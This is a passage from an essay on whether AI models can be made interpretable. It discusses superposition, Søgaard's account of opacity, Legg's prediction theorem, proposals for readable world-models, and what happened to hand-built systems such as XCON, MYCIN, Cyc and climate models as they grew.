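In a comment on 1a3orn's essay, an interpretability researcher agreed that inherently readable designs seemed doomed, but objected to the suggestion that networks are hard to read only because of the subject matter they learn. The researcher said networks also have confused, untidy representations of their own, giving superposition as an example. 1a3orn accepted that the essay had covered such difficulties too briefly. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, a prominent researcher in the field, similarly calls real models "messy and ugly and cursed".

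*Superposition* stores more concepts than there are neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity spread over several neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how two neurons could represent five concepts. On a graph with one neuron's activity on each axis, each concept has its own direction from the center, and the directions are evenly spaced like the corners of a pentagon. A concept's score is how far the activity reaches in its direction. If only "apple" is active, at strength 1, then "apple" scores 1, its two neighbors score 0.31 and the other two score −0.81, so a threshold of 0.5 correctly detects only "apple". But if its neighbors, "dog" and "heart", are both active at strength 1 and "apple" is not, they each score only 0.19, while "apple" scores 0.62. The network would then wrongly detect "apple" and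 miss "dog" and "heart".

Such mistakes are rare if the concepts seldom occur together, so the scheme can be an efficient use of limited space. But it makes the network harder to understand, because each neuron takes part in several concepts and can't be given a single meaning. The same essay describes a very small network, trained by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, that had 30 neurons to represent 400 features.

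Superposition comes partly from the subject matter, since a network needs it only when it has more things to represent than neurons. But the architecture matters too. An ordinary decision tree stores each question in its own place, so a reader doesn't have to separate it from others first. A transformer can overlap its variables, as Lindner and colleagues' compressed model did. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread treats superposition as one of several barriers before a final challenge, to "actually understand the neural network". Byrnes and 1a3orn expect that final challenge with any architecture, while superposition is an extra difficulty that networks add.

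Models of the same subject also seem to differ in how hard they are to interpret, which is some evidence that the subject alone doesn't determine the difficulty. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared nine vision models using psychophysical experiments. None of the state-of-the-art models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the latest generation appeared even less interpretable than older architectures. Neither model size nor training set size had a measurable effect. The evidence is limited because the experiments measured only one form of interpretability, and the newer models are also more accurate, so they may have learned more about images.

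Another advantage of structured models came up in the discussion under Wentworth's post. If researchers discovered that a neural network was carrying out a known algorithm for Bayesian inference on a big Bayesian network, that would be a huge advance, even if the Bayesian network itself remained largely unreadable. Anyone who builds a Bayesian network directly starts with that understanding. Another participant guessed that if we need 1,000 more units of understanding before we can safely trust big models with critical decisions, turning a neural network into a slightly simpler and fully labeled Bayesian network might supply between one and five. No measurement supports this estimate, but it shows that someone can accept every advantage of structure and still think the advantages are small.

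### Which properties make a network opaque

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, the philosopher and computer scientist Anders Søgaard (2024) distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A model is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does. It is *training-opaque* if they can't say how its parameters came from its training data. Inference-opacity is the kind that matters for reading a finished model.

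He considers five common properties of deep networks: very many parameters, continuous values, nonlinear functions, hidden variables with no defined meaning, and learning from small batches of data in a particular order. He takes a small model that everyone finds transparent, such as a decision tree, adds one of these properties, and asks whether the model becomes opaque. He does this by reasoning about examples, not by running experiments on readers.

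Under this test, only size makes a model inference-opaque. Søgaard's example is a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word of a movie review as if the words were independent. For a 50-word review, we can say that four positive words outweighed two negative ones. As reviews get longer, the list of relevant words becomes too long for anyone to hold in short-term memory, like the terms of the 10,000-input linear model. A decision tree with millions of nested questions is also too large to hold in short-term memory.

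The other properties don't make small models hard to understand. Small naive Bayes classifiers, for example, use continuous values. People cope with simple tax systems, which are nonlinear because the rate changes at a threshold. Søgaard chains two such functions and shows that the result is x when x is at most 15, 4x + 3 from there up to 30, and 12x + 19 above 30. He compares hidden variables to mass, a convenient shorthand for volume times density. This comparison is a little too favorable, since people already have a word for mass, but a reader could work out an unnamed combination of two inputs as well.

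Søgaard argues that training order doesn't matter for inference-opacity, because a network's random starting weights could, by enormous luck, be identical to those of a trained network. The two would be equally hard to read, though only one had seen any data. This is less of a problem than it looks for people who recommend restricting how a system is built, because Søgaard's definition covers only what experts can learn by inspecting the model. People who build a model by hand also have a record of what they meant each part to do. Someone who had the weights of Lindner and colleagues' compiled transformer, but not the program it was compiled from, would have to work out what each number was for.

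Søgaard proposes, as a bold hypothesis, that no small model is inference-opaque, and he admits that he can't prove size is the only cause. His analysis is good evidence that changing the architecture won't by itself make a very large model readable. It is much weaker evidence that architecture makes no difference, because he tests only whether a property is enough to make a *small* model opaque. Superposition isn't enough, since anyone can work through the pentagon with a calculator. But in a model with millions of neurons, it could still add years of work that a reader of an equally large decision tree wouldn't have to do. Søgaard considers the objection that the properties cause opacity in combination, but much of his reply also relies on small models, such as small random forests (collections of decision trees).

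The argument therefore depends most on the premise that a vast collection of unnamed parts is hard to understand, whatever kind of parts they are. The other three premises could all be true even if people could easily read a learned program with a billion lines but not a network with a billion weights. Søgaard's examples and Byrnes's trillion parameters support the claim that no choice of parts would make such a large collection easy to read. They don't support the stronger claim in Wentworth's title, that networks are no harder to read than the alternatives. Superposition, the vision experiments and Wentworth's own concession about equal-size systems all count against that stronger claim.

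This premise also leaves out the possibility that a model's parts are in some order. Shane Legg proved in 2006 that only a complex program can learn to predict very complex sequences, but a complex program can still be well arranged. A telephone directory with a million entries is too long to hold in mind, but people can find any number in it within a minute because the entries are in alphabetical order.

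## Whether a complex model can still be well organised

A telephone directory can't be short, because its numbers follow no rule that would let anyone work them out. A theorem proves something similar for programs that make predictions. It doesn't rule out AI that is both powerful and readable, though some people on LessWrong cite it as a reason to give up on that goal.

### A predictor as complex as its subject

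Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, treats the world as an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. A predictor is a program that reads the bits so far and guesses the next one. It succeeds if it is always right from some point on, with no limit on how long it takes or how many mistakes it makes before then.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that writes it out. The sequence 010101… has very low complexity, because "write 01 forever" is a short program. A sequence that begins with the results of a million coin flips has a complexity of about a million bits, since there is usually no shorter way to record the flips than to list them.

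According to the theorem, a predictor that can learn *every* sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least about n bits. (The "about" allows for a constant that stays the same however large n is.)

The proof constructs a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. Suppose the predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. Before the sequence starts there is a tie, so it guesses 0, and we write 1. Now 1 is more common, so it guesses 1, and we write 0. That makes another tie, so it guesses 0, and we write 1. The result is 101010…, a simple pattern that the predictor gets wrong every time. We could add a special rule for alternating bits, but the same method would produce another sequence that defeats the patched predictor.

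We can generate the contrary sequence using only the predictor and a short instruction to run it and flip each guess. If the instruction takes 50 bits, a 1,000-bit predictor fails on some sequence with a complexity of at most 1,050 bits, and a predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must be longer than 999,950 bits. Legg also shows that slightly more than n bits is enough to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits, so the bound is nearly exact.

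### What the theorem leaves open

A predictor has to cope only with the one world we live in, not with every possible sequence of a given complexity, and a short program can predict some complex sequences. Legg points out that a program that always guesses 0 will eventually be right about any sequence that ends in endless 0s, however complicated the beginning was. Or suppose that a random block of a million bits repeats forever. A short program can wait for the block to repeat and then copy it. The program has to store the million bits, but it gets them from the data, so nobody has to write them in. The theorem limits how short the learning algorithm can be, but we can infer little from it about how much learned content any particular subject requires.

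The sequences that do demand a complex predictor are also very strange. Legg proves that one short predictor can learn any sequence for which some program, from some point on, reaches the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. If a sequence defeats this predictor, every program that writes it out must break that limit again and again. For the 300th bit, the limit is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Weather and English prose presumably don't depend on calculations of that size.

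The short predictor is too slow to use. To guess the 51st bit, it runs every program of up to 50 bits for 2⁵¹ steps each, about 5 × 10³⁰ steps in total. A computer that managed 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 160,000 years. Legg notes that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that include running time, because flipping a bit adds almost none. But that version is still about whole classes of sequences, so Byrnes's point that somebody or something has to record the color of tires is better evidence that a practical model of our world must be large.

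Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't measure how well organised something is. Encrypting a telephone directory with a standard cipher makes it look like noise to anyone without the key, but barely changes its complexity, because a program that prints the directory needs only the cipher and the key added to it to print the encrypted version. People can find a number in the original within a minute, but can't use the encrypted version without the key. So we can't infer from a lower bound on a trained model's complexity whether the model will be more like the directory or its encrypted version.

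Legg does prove a pessimistic result about analyzing powerful predictors. Beyond a certain n, nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to n bits, even though such predictors exist. If such proofs existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one it found, and print the corresponding predictor. The program would then be a short description of a predictor that, by the theorem, has no short description. Legg estimates that the limit is on the order of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of ordinary text.

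This matters to anyone who hopes for proofs about advanced AI, but it rules out only a very strong kind of claim, that a program will master everything in a vast class. An engineer could still prove that a program always halts, or that it never reads an applicant's race.

### From a short algorithm to something like noise

Cole Wyeth, who writes on AI safety and the theory of prediction, applies the theorem to finished models. *Glass box learners want to be black box* examines the hope of making AI safe by writing a beautiful algorithm for intelligence. Wyeth thinks that someone could write a fairly short algorithm, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise.

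Transformers are the main example. A trained language model can pick up new patterns from the text it is given, so it is itself a predictor, and a highly complicated one, as we would expect from Legg's theorem.

The fit is loose, because no one needs a language model to learn *every* sequence up to some complexity. Wyeth acknowledges this kind of looseness, calling the essay "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification".

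Another of Wyeth's reasons is that a fully compressed file looks random, because any remaining pattern would allow further compression. If understanding the world means compressing it, a mind that understood a great deal would look like noise to an outsider, though the right machine could still run it. Wyeth also cites Blum's speedup theorem, which shows that some artificial problems have no fastest program. A commenter explained that one can always speed up such a program by replacing a long calculation with a stored answer, so each improvement adds facts that follow no readable pattern.

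Real models are probably nowhere near maximum compression. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, mentions the "lottery ticket hypothesis", which proposes that a large network is likely to contain a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained alone. If that is roughly right, large networks are much bigger than they need to be, and their illegibility must have a cause other than compression. Designers can also choose not to compress fully. Programmers, for example, gladly accept the extra length that comments, full variable names and separate functions add to a program.

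### What an explanation leaves out

Sarkar considers the same problem from the reader's side. An explanation translates a model's calculations into terms that a doctor or a loan officer can use, and compresses them. Researchers have repeatedly found that too much information overwhelms people and ruins the explanation. Because readers can take in only so much, explanations of larger models have to leave out more.

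At Sarkar's figure of 350 words a minute for reading speed, a one-minute explanation has one word for every 500 parameters of a model with 175,000 parameters, and one word for every 500 million parameters of GPT-3. A good diagram may convey more than words in the same space, but if the form stays the same, the ratio of explanation to parameters still falls as models grow.

Sarkar estimates that GPT-3's training text came to about 245 billion words. Someone who wanted to read all of it rather than a summary, at 350 words a minute for eight hours every day, would get through 168,000 words a day and finish in just under 4,000 years. But the network may have kept far less than it was trained on. If only 1% of the text is worth reading, the job would take 40 years, and if only 0.01% is, it would take about five months. The reading time therefore depends heavily on how much the model stores.

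However, leaving things out is not always harmful. Sarkar notes that engineers can predict how water flows from equations that ignore its molecules. A glass of water contains about 8 × 10²⁴ molecules, so this compression is far more extreme than any in AI, yet few people object to it. Similarly, a manager can understand that an employee was late because her bus was canceled without knowing what her neurons were doing.

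The compression ratio is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation is good. That depends on whether the system can be described at a level where most of the detail stops making a difference. Water has such a level, but three planets pulling on each other generally don't. Although the law of gravity is short and every part of the system is known, astronomers have to approximate the planets' paths numerically, step by step.

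### Complex but navigable

Some people think a model of the world has to be huge but can still be well organised. *Research Agenda* (Ruthenis, 2025) sets out a plan for producing a world-model that is both powerful and readable. When a commenter cited Legg's theorem against the plan, Ruthenis replied that high Kolmogorov complexity doesn't make something an irreducible mess. Wikipedia is also very complex, but people can use it as they use a telephone directory, by looking up only what they want.

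This reply is correct as far as the theorem goes. If a billion articles are organised under headings that each lead to ten narrower ones, a reader can reach any article in nine choices, and she needs only twelve if the collection grows to a trillion.

But looking something up is different from checking everything. ImageNet, a collection of 14 million pictures used to train vision models, is sorted into named categories. Some of the names were racist and homophobic slurs, in plain English, and they stayed there for years until researchers went looking for them. By Sarkar's figures, one person spending 30 seconds on each picture would need about 40 years to go through them all. The categories helped people find what they wanted, but didn't reveal a problem nobody had thought to look for.

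Wikipedia is also an easy case because its articles don't calculate anything, and readers draw the conclusions themselves. A world-model has to combine facts from many places to make a prediction. We couldn't tell from its entry for tires what it would predict about a muddy tire on a wet road unless we also knew which other entries the calculation used. For us to understand the model, its entries must be well organised and must affect each other through a small number of known channels.

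Ruthenis thinks the world itself is arranged this way. People understand complicated things by *chunking*. They break them into parts, understand the parts separately, and then understand the whole in terms of the parts. To predict how one company will do, we ask how the state of the economy affects it, without working out the effect on every other company. Among 1,000 companies there are 499,500 pairs. If companies affected each other only through the overall economy, we would need only 1,000 links, one for each company.

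This idea comes from research on *natural abstractions*, which Wentworth is pursuing with David Lorell. In its simplest form, the claim is that the low-level parts of a system are independent of each other once we know its high-level state. If that is generally true, we can understand the world in steps, each small enough to fit in a person's working memory once they understand the earlier steps.

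Companies do affect each other directly, as when a supplier goes bankrupt and a particular factory stops. So the claim can only be approximately true, and it is not clear how good the approximation is. In a discussion of Wentworth's research, a commenter pointed out that methanol freezes at −98°C and that no textbook explains why it isn't −96°C, because the answer depends on countless interactions between molecules. Chemists can calculate the figure with a simulation whose code they understand, but nobody can explain intuitively why it gives that result. Another commenter thought that rules of thumb and comparisons with other molecules might explain why the figure isn't −108°C. That seems right, and it suggests that a model can be well organised if we need only rough answers, but that each gain in accuracy will add detail that no hierarchy can organise.

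Ruthenis offers the human mind as proof that a readable world-model is possible, since people can inspect their own. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because someone may be able to explain what she knows about tax law but not how she recognizes her sister's voice. Ruthenis concedes that parts of our world-models may be open only to intuition, but considers them "symbolic enough", and would be satisfied with an artificial model that we understood as well as we understand our own. That level of understanding would be enough for some purposes, but it would leave out much of what Byrnes had in mind when he asked about Ed Witten's intuitions.

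The large simulators that a commenter raised against Wentworth are better evidence, because they do calculate. In a game engine such as Unity, one part works out collisions and another draws the picture, so an engineer fixing a ball that bounces too high can ignore the lighting. People can also work on RenderMan and GLEAMviz piece by piece. These programs show that a big working model can stay organised when people divide it along lines they already understand. The commenter admitted that getting a machine to do the dividing was the difficult part, and that automatic program-writing was then at an early stage.

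### Looking for the shortest readable program

Ruthenis proposes to produce the world-model by running a powerful compression process on a large and varied body of data, rather than writing it by hand. The length of the result would be measured in a language people can read, such as Python. Repetition takes up space, so the shortest program would state each thing once and refer back to it. With facts about 10,000 kinds of tire, for instance, recording once that tires are black and then listing the exceptions takes less space than recording the color of each kind.

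A neural network would do badly on this measure. We can write one out in Python, but only by listing every parameter, and GPT-3's would fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Ruthenis is betting that a much shorter program exists, in which each definition builds on simpler ones. It might use concepts nobody has thought of yet, but a reader could trace any term back to ordinary Python and work forward again. This would be something like studying a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

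Ruthenis therefore expects compression to produce order, while Wyeth expects it to produce noise. Both can be partly right. Stating shared facts once makes a program more orderly. But in code golf, where programmers compete to write the shortest possible code, they will use one variable for two unrelated purposes to save a few characters. Superposition in neural networks saves space in a similar way. Ruthenis expects a fair amount of code-golfing and hopes that practical adjustments would reduce it. The best model for a human reader is probably somewhat longer than the shortest one.

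Earlier attempts to learn readable structures from data mostly disappointed. Ruthenis argues that a readable structure may be a good end result, but that searching only among readable structures is a bad way to find it. If we start with sparse diagrams and keep adding features that make the right one easier to find, we soon arrive at something like a neural network. So the plan allows the process to use any method, as long as it ends with a readable program.

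The work is at an early stage. As of September 2025, Ruthenis considered the theory well developed for learning a high-level concept once we know which low-level variables it summarizes. A harder part of the problem is recognizing the same thing when it appears in different variables. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, a small pattern called a glider moves across the grid, so no fixed set of cells makes up the glider. Ruthenis had an informal understanding of how to handle this, but no mathematics for it yet.

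The remaining part is to divide raw data into many examples of the same thing. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* reports little work on this so far. The problem is circular, because a process must recognize several examples of a concept to learn it, but needs some concepts already to recognize the examples.

Ruthenis has since estimated a 50% chance of having the theory ready within 2027, and an 80% chance by the end of 2028. But the definition of a well-structured world-model is unfinished. Ruthenis also warns that getting the algorithm to run in a reasonable time might take a discovery as big as deep learning.

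A researcher who works on learning programs from data was skeptical. The plan seemed to require a revolution in that field, which had used hierarchical representations for decades, and it wasn't clear what Ruthenis knew that others in the field didn't. Ruthenis answered that someone who wanted to travel at 120 km/h before the invention of the car might have thought it would take a revolution in horse-breeding. It's fair to say that a different approach could make such a revolution unnecessary, but someone would still have to develop that approach.

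Another commenter objected that there is no end to what one could learn about the world. A sufficiently keen observer could discover mathematical theorems in the wrinkles of a shirt. On this view, only a system with goals has a reason to study one thing rather than another. Ruthenis replied that people could choose the data, for example by training a model only on biology. That would also make the model smaller, but it would no longer cover the whole range of human knowledge, which was what made the problem so hard.

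### Steering networks towards order

A less radical idea is to keep neural networks and change how we train them. The researcher who answered Wei Dai's guess about unreadable pseudocode thinks the possible settings of a network's parameters may include a simple region that training could steer even a human-level AI into.

The usual way to make training favor a simpler model is *regularization*, which adds a penalty for complexity to the error that training tries to reduce. Suppose one network has an error of 0.100 and uses 1,000 connections, while another has an error of 0.102 and uses 100. Without a penalty, training favors the larger network. With a penalty of 0.00001 per connection, the totals are 0.110 and 0.103, so training favors the smaller one. Networks trained to be sparse rely on the same idea. The smaller network has fewer connections to understand, though it may still be poorly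 organized.

The researcher had ideas about how to do this for large systems. The researcher also had a more theoretical reason for hope, since mathematicians have already found simple theories of some parts of intelligence, such as probability and rational choice, but admitted that this hope might reflect a bias from training in a laboratory devoted to such theories.

A critic replied that the simple theories are far too slow to run. Legg's short predictor, which needs 160,000 years for a single bit, is an extreme case. Most of the work in building an intelligent machine goes into shortcuts, so someone who understood only the underlying theory would not understand most of the machine. The researcher answered that shortcuts often have their own mathematical structure, as they do in the study of algorithms, and that we need to understand only the machines we build. Both answers are reasonable,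 but they describe a machine we could understand and give little reason to think that training will produce one.

Designers could also fix some of the organization in advance. In the discussion of 1a3orn's essay, a commenter who had spent years studying the brain suggested building AI from big matrices joined in specific, permanent ways, with deliberate bottlenecks between them. Connecting every unit in one 1,000-unit module to every unit in another of the same size creates a million connections to study. Routing everything through ten numbers reduces that to 20,000, and a reader can see what passes between the modules by watching those ten numbers.

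Bottlenecks seem like the most practical of these proposals, but they only limit how much information passes between modules. Ten 16-bit numbers have 2¹⁶⁰ possible combinations, and the trained model might use them in a way that makes no sense to us. Each module could also be as tangled inside as before.

1a3orn welcomed this approach and thought separating a world-model from the part of a system that judges outcomes would probably make both easier to interpret. But 1a3orn suspected that modularity has limits, because cleverer animals seem to have more brain tissue with no fixed function. The commenter disagreed, saying that the brain's long-range wiring is mostly in place before birth, and that after a stroke only the neurons right next to the damage take over much of the lost work. Somebody else pointed out that artificial networks can learn a great variety of things with completely fixed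 wiring, by changing the strengths of their connections. The brain doesn't settle the matter. A more worrying remark was that people had already tried many modular designs without much success.

### A readable equivalent that nobody can find

1a3orn doubts that we could find a tidy program that does everything a large network does, even if one exists. 1a3orn's example is converting networks into decision trees, and a tiny network is enough to show how this works.

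A network can measure the gap between two numbers, x and y, with two units. One unit computes max(x − y, 0), the other computes max(y − x, 0), and the output adds them. If x is 7 and y is 4, the units give 3 and 0, and the answer is 3. The equivalent decision tree has one test, whether x is greater than y. If it is, the answer is x − y, and if not, it is y − x.

The same method works for any network of this type. Each unit outputs its weighted sum if it is on and 0 if it is off. Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula. So we can build a tree with a question about each unit in turn, and put the matching formula at the end of each path.

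A network that adds up the gaps between 100 separate pairs of numbers has 200 units, but we can understand it quickly because it does one simple thing 100 times. The equivalent tree needs a different formula for every combination of which number is larger in each pair. That comes to 2¹⁰⁰ endpoints, or more than 10³⁰, which is too many to store, let alone learn from examples.

The tree behaves exactly like the network, and models of its kind have a reputation for being readable, but the conversion has destroyed all the organization that made the network easy to understand. A tree of this kind can't define a part once and use it 100 times. This supports 1a3orn's doubts about searching for readable equivalents, but also Ruthenis's preference for programs, which can reuse their parts, over diagrams and trees.

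Some critics thought the example missed the point. They wanted the algorithm that the network actually carries out, which can't be much bigger than the network itself, rather than just any equivalent. One argued that training evidently finds this algorithm, so the search can't take more computation than training does, and that people who understood what they were looking for could surely do better than a blind search.

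Training finds the weights, so the computation it uses limits how hard they are to find. Turning the weights into a clear description is a separate job, and nothing in the argument limits how long that will take. In the network of 100 pairs, the job is easy as long as each pair has its own two units. If training had spread the pairs across all 200 units, the short description would still be correct, but it would be much harder to discover.

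Another critic had a better example, from chess. An algorithm that learns decision trees might never find a good way to judge chess positions if it started from nothing. But programmers who knew the game wrote what were essentially decision trees by hand, and these trees worked quite well until neural networks replaced them. The critic thought that without networks, progress by hand would have been slower, but not astronomically slower. We can't test this. Judging a chess position is also a narrow task, with 64 squares and a few kinds of piece, and the programmers could draw on centuries of books about how to do it.

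## What happened to hand-built systems as they grew

Configuring a computer is also a narrow task, but the parts change much more often than the rules of chess. Around 1980, customers of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) chose the parts of a VAX-11 computer from a wide range. Some orders included incompatible parts, and others left out essential ones. DEC's technical editors fixed the orders by hand, which created a bottleneck, and many attempts to automate the job had failed.

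John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University succeeded with a program of if-then rules, which he called R1 and DEC renamed XCON. It corrected each order and produced diagrams of where the parts should go. McDermott's *The Formative Years* reports that a typical computer system had about 90 components and that DEC's factories had used the program regularly since January 1980. People wrote every rule, and DEC kept adding rules for years, so XCON is a good test of whether people can understand a program written by hand.

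### XCON

The version of XCON that Carnegie Mellon delivered in 1980 had about 750 rules. *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account of his time at DEC, puts the total at about 1,000 a year or so later and 2,500 by about 1984. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives 6,200. By September 1988 there were 10,129, according to *Configuring the Computer System*, a set of University of Auckland course notes.

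The program worked well but was hard to change. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of lecture notes from Middlesex University, reports that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98% accuracy, which would leave between 1,600 and 4,000 orders wrong. DEC claimed that the program saved about $40 million a year.

Even when XCON was small, engineers needed long training to understand and maintain its rules. The DEC engineers who took over its maintenance mostly had no background in AI, and none of them knew OPS-4, the language the rules were written in. Polit says they needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain the system on their own. DEC later gave its new AI engineers a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

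By 1987, about half of XCON's 6,200 rules were changing every year, or roughly 12 changes per working day. Soloway and colleagues report that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming increasingly hard to change. In *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) call the maintenance problem "a nightmare" and blame it on rules whose functions and roles nobody had properly specified.

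The Auckland notes give an approximate English translation of one rule, which decides whether a particular disk drive can go into a cabinet. The rule has 14 conditions and 5 actions. Some conditions describe hardware, such as the type of drive and whether the top space in the cabinet is free, but at least six mostly control when the rule runs. One checks that the program has reached the stage of mounting parts in containers. Another makes the rule wait until the program has dealt with every drive on a different kind of connection, and two more check that the program hasn't already done this rule's work.

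If an engineer edits the rule for those other drives and accidentally makes it leave one unplaced, the first rule will never run, even though nobody has changed it and neither rule names the other. To predict the effect of her edit, she has to know which of several thousand other rules depend on those drives being placed.

Rule-based systems also need a way to choose when several rules match at once. The interpreter, which runs the rules, usually has a built-in preference, such as picking the most specific rule. A new rule with one extra condition can therefore take over cases that an older rule used to handle. Yen and colleagues built a system in which each rule calls a named operation, and each operation specifies how to choose between the ways of carrying it out. In their example, opening a car's door triggers an operation called "display status", and separate procedures check the tires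 and the brake fluid. An engineer can add a battery check by writing another procedure, without changing the rule.

DEC's own solution was to rewrite XCON in a new rule language, RIME. The product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain, so DEC divided the rules into modules that different maintainers could specialize in. Soloway and colleagues assessed the rewrite while DEC was still working on it, so their paper shows what DEC hoped for but little about how well the new version worked over time.

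XCON's maintainers understood it well enough to revise about 3,000 rules a year by hand and keep a factory running on the results, whereas nobody could keep a large neural network up to date by editing 3,000 of its weights. But the maintainers lost the ability to predict what else would change when they edited a rule.

### The reasons MYCIN's rules left out

In the Auckland notes, a comment beside each condition explains the condition's purpose. One comment says the drive has to go at the top of the cabinet because its disk is removable, which the rule doesn't mention. The computer would configure the order the same way without the comment, so a programmer in a hurry could easily leave it out.

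MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s that diagnosed infections and recommended drugs, left such reasons out. Its builders had worked with doctors to write its few hundred rules. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) use MYCIN as a well-known example of a system with explicit, specialized knowledge, and warn that such systems often don't specify the limits of what they know.

Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, found how much MYCIN's rules left out when he tried to teach medical students from them. The program seemed well suited to teaching because it could display explanations of its reasoning. In one consultation, it displays a question about whether the patient's resistance to infection is already weakened. When the user types "why", it prints that this will help determine whether his immune system is suppressed. After a second "why",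 it prints that this will help determine whether he has received steroids, and after a third, that steroids bear on which organism is causing his meningitis.

All of these answers name a rule that the program is trying to apply. MYCIN couldn't answer a student who asked why a rule was true. For example, one of its rules was not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but nobody had put that reason into the program. A doctor who knows the reason might still give tetracycline to a seven-year-old whose life was in danger if nothing else would work, but a student who knows only the rule can't tell whether to make that exception.

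The order of MYCIN's questions was even more misleading. Within a rule, the author chose the order of the conditions, often for a good medical reason that went unrecorded. For example, the steroids rule checks whether the infection is meningitis before checking whether it is bacterial. The order of the rules had no medical reason, since MYCIN tried them in the order people had typed them in. It would ask about alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroids rule was number 543. A student trying to learn diagnosis from the transcript could have mistaken this order for a strategy.

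The numbers also need interpretation. The steroids rule attaches 0.4 to the bacterium *E. coli*. Clancey explains that in causal rules like this one, the number generally combines how likely a cause is with how important it is to consider when choosing treatment, so it isn't purely a probability. A rare but deadly infection could get a higher number than a common, harmless one.

When Clancey's group asked physicians for the missing reasons behind rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't give any, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly making them up as they went. I think this is the paper's most important finding for this question, because it means some of the knowledge was already opaque to the people who had it, and writing it down as a rule didn't change that.

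Not every rule had this problem. "If the patient is male, then the patient is not pregnant" needs no further justification. Clancey was also able to reconstruct the reason missing from the steroids rule. Steroids weaken the immune response, which allows bacteria that normally live in the body to cause an infection. He could work this out because the rule mentions steroids, bacteria and meningitis, which medicine already explains.

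### Cyc

MYCIN covered a small part of medicine, while Cyc was meant to cover common sense. Doug Lenat started Cyc in 1984 and planned to have people write down, in logic, what everybody knows. One example in Lenat (1995) is "You have to be awake to eat". Others are that noses are usually visible but hearts are not, and that cutting peanut butter in two leaves two smaller lumps, but sawing a table in two doesn't make two tables. He writes that these "and a million more like them" are too obvious to appear even in children's encyclopedias.

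According to Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions, cost $200 million and took 2,000 person-years. That is 15,000 assertions per person-year, at a little under $7 each. Lenat had predicted that Cyc would eventually know enough to start learning for itself, by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments. He repeatedly said this was close, but it never happened.

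MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that the people behind Cyc considered it ready for practical use. But Liu's summary of the essay, *Cyc*, describes the company behind the project as secretive and insular, and finds no evidence that its product has general intelligence.

These criticisms are about what Cyc could do, and they don't establish that its own engineers couldn't understand it. Byrnes mentioned Cyc when he argued that a complete hand-written description of the world would be too long for anyone to take in. Cyc is good evidence for a different step in his argument, that people can't write down enough, but weaker evidence that the result would be unreadable. At ten seconds per assertion, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 42 years to read all of Cyc, so a company could pay a team of 42 to read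 it in one year.

A reviewer can read every assertion and still be far from knowing what the system will conclude. For example, "You have to be awake to eat" seems safe, but some people eat while sleepwalking. Given that a man ate at 3 a.m., the system might conclude that he was awake, and therefore that he would remember eating. Each step would follow from a statement that almost any reader would approve. To catch the mistake beforehand, a reviewer would have to think of sleepwalking when reading the assertion about eating.

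### Climate models

Climate modelers have an advantage that Lenat lacked, because much of a climate model's content comes from physics. These models can exceed a million lines of code, written over decades by people who understand the atmosphere and oceans well. The models also have obvious parts. Creel's list includes sub-models for air circulation, ocean circulation, sea ice, vegetation and the reflectivity of clouds.

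The trouble comes from joining the parts. When scientists add a new sub-model, they have to adjust the others to fit, often with *kludges*, the unprincipled local fixes that Creel complains of. In *Holism, Entrenchment, and the Future of Climate Model Pluralism* (2010), the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argue that these adjustments tie the sub-models together so closely that nobody can trace the whole model's success or failure to any one sub-model.

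This can happen when errors cancel out. Suppose the cloud module reflects 3 watts per square meter too much sunlight. To correct the total, the modelers adjust the sea ice until it reflects 3 watts too little. When someone installs a perfect cloud module years later, the total becomes 3 watts too low, and the new module seems to be at fault even though the error is in the sea ice.

Twenty modules, each with an old and a new version, can be combined in just over a million ways. If each run took a week on the only available computer, testing every combination would take about 20,000 years. Game engine engineers rarely face this problem because modules such as collision code and lighting mostly don't affect each other.

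Lenhard and Winsberg conclude that the kind of transparency they have in mind is impossible "by any method" for some complex climate models. The philosopher Paul Humphreys thinks that where opacity can't be removed, scientists should stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. Creel agrees that some kludging will remain but rejects this advice. Scientists often can check a result only by examining how the computer produced it, and they may be able to understand how a section of code works even if they can't state the algorithm of the whole program.

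I think Creel's argument is more convincing. A modeler can run the cloud module alone and compare it with satellite measurements, which would reveal the extra 3 watts. But this works only where somebody has measured what the module is supposed to represent, and it won't explain an error that appears only when two modules run together. A diagram that divides a model into modules is therefore only limited evidence that people can study the parts separately.

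### A microprocessor without its manual

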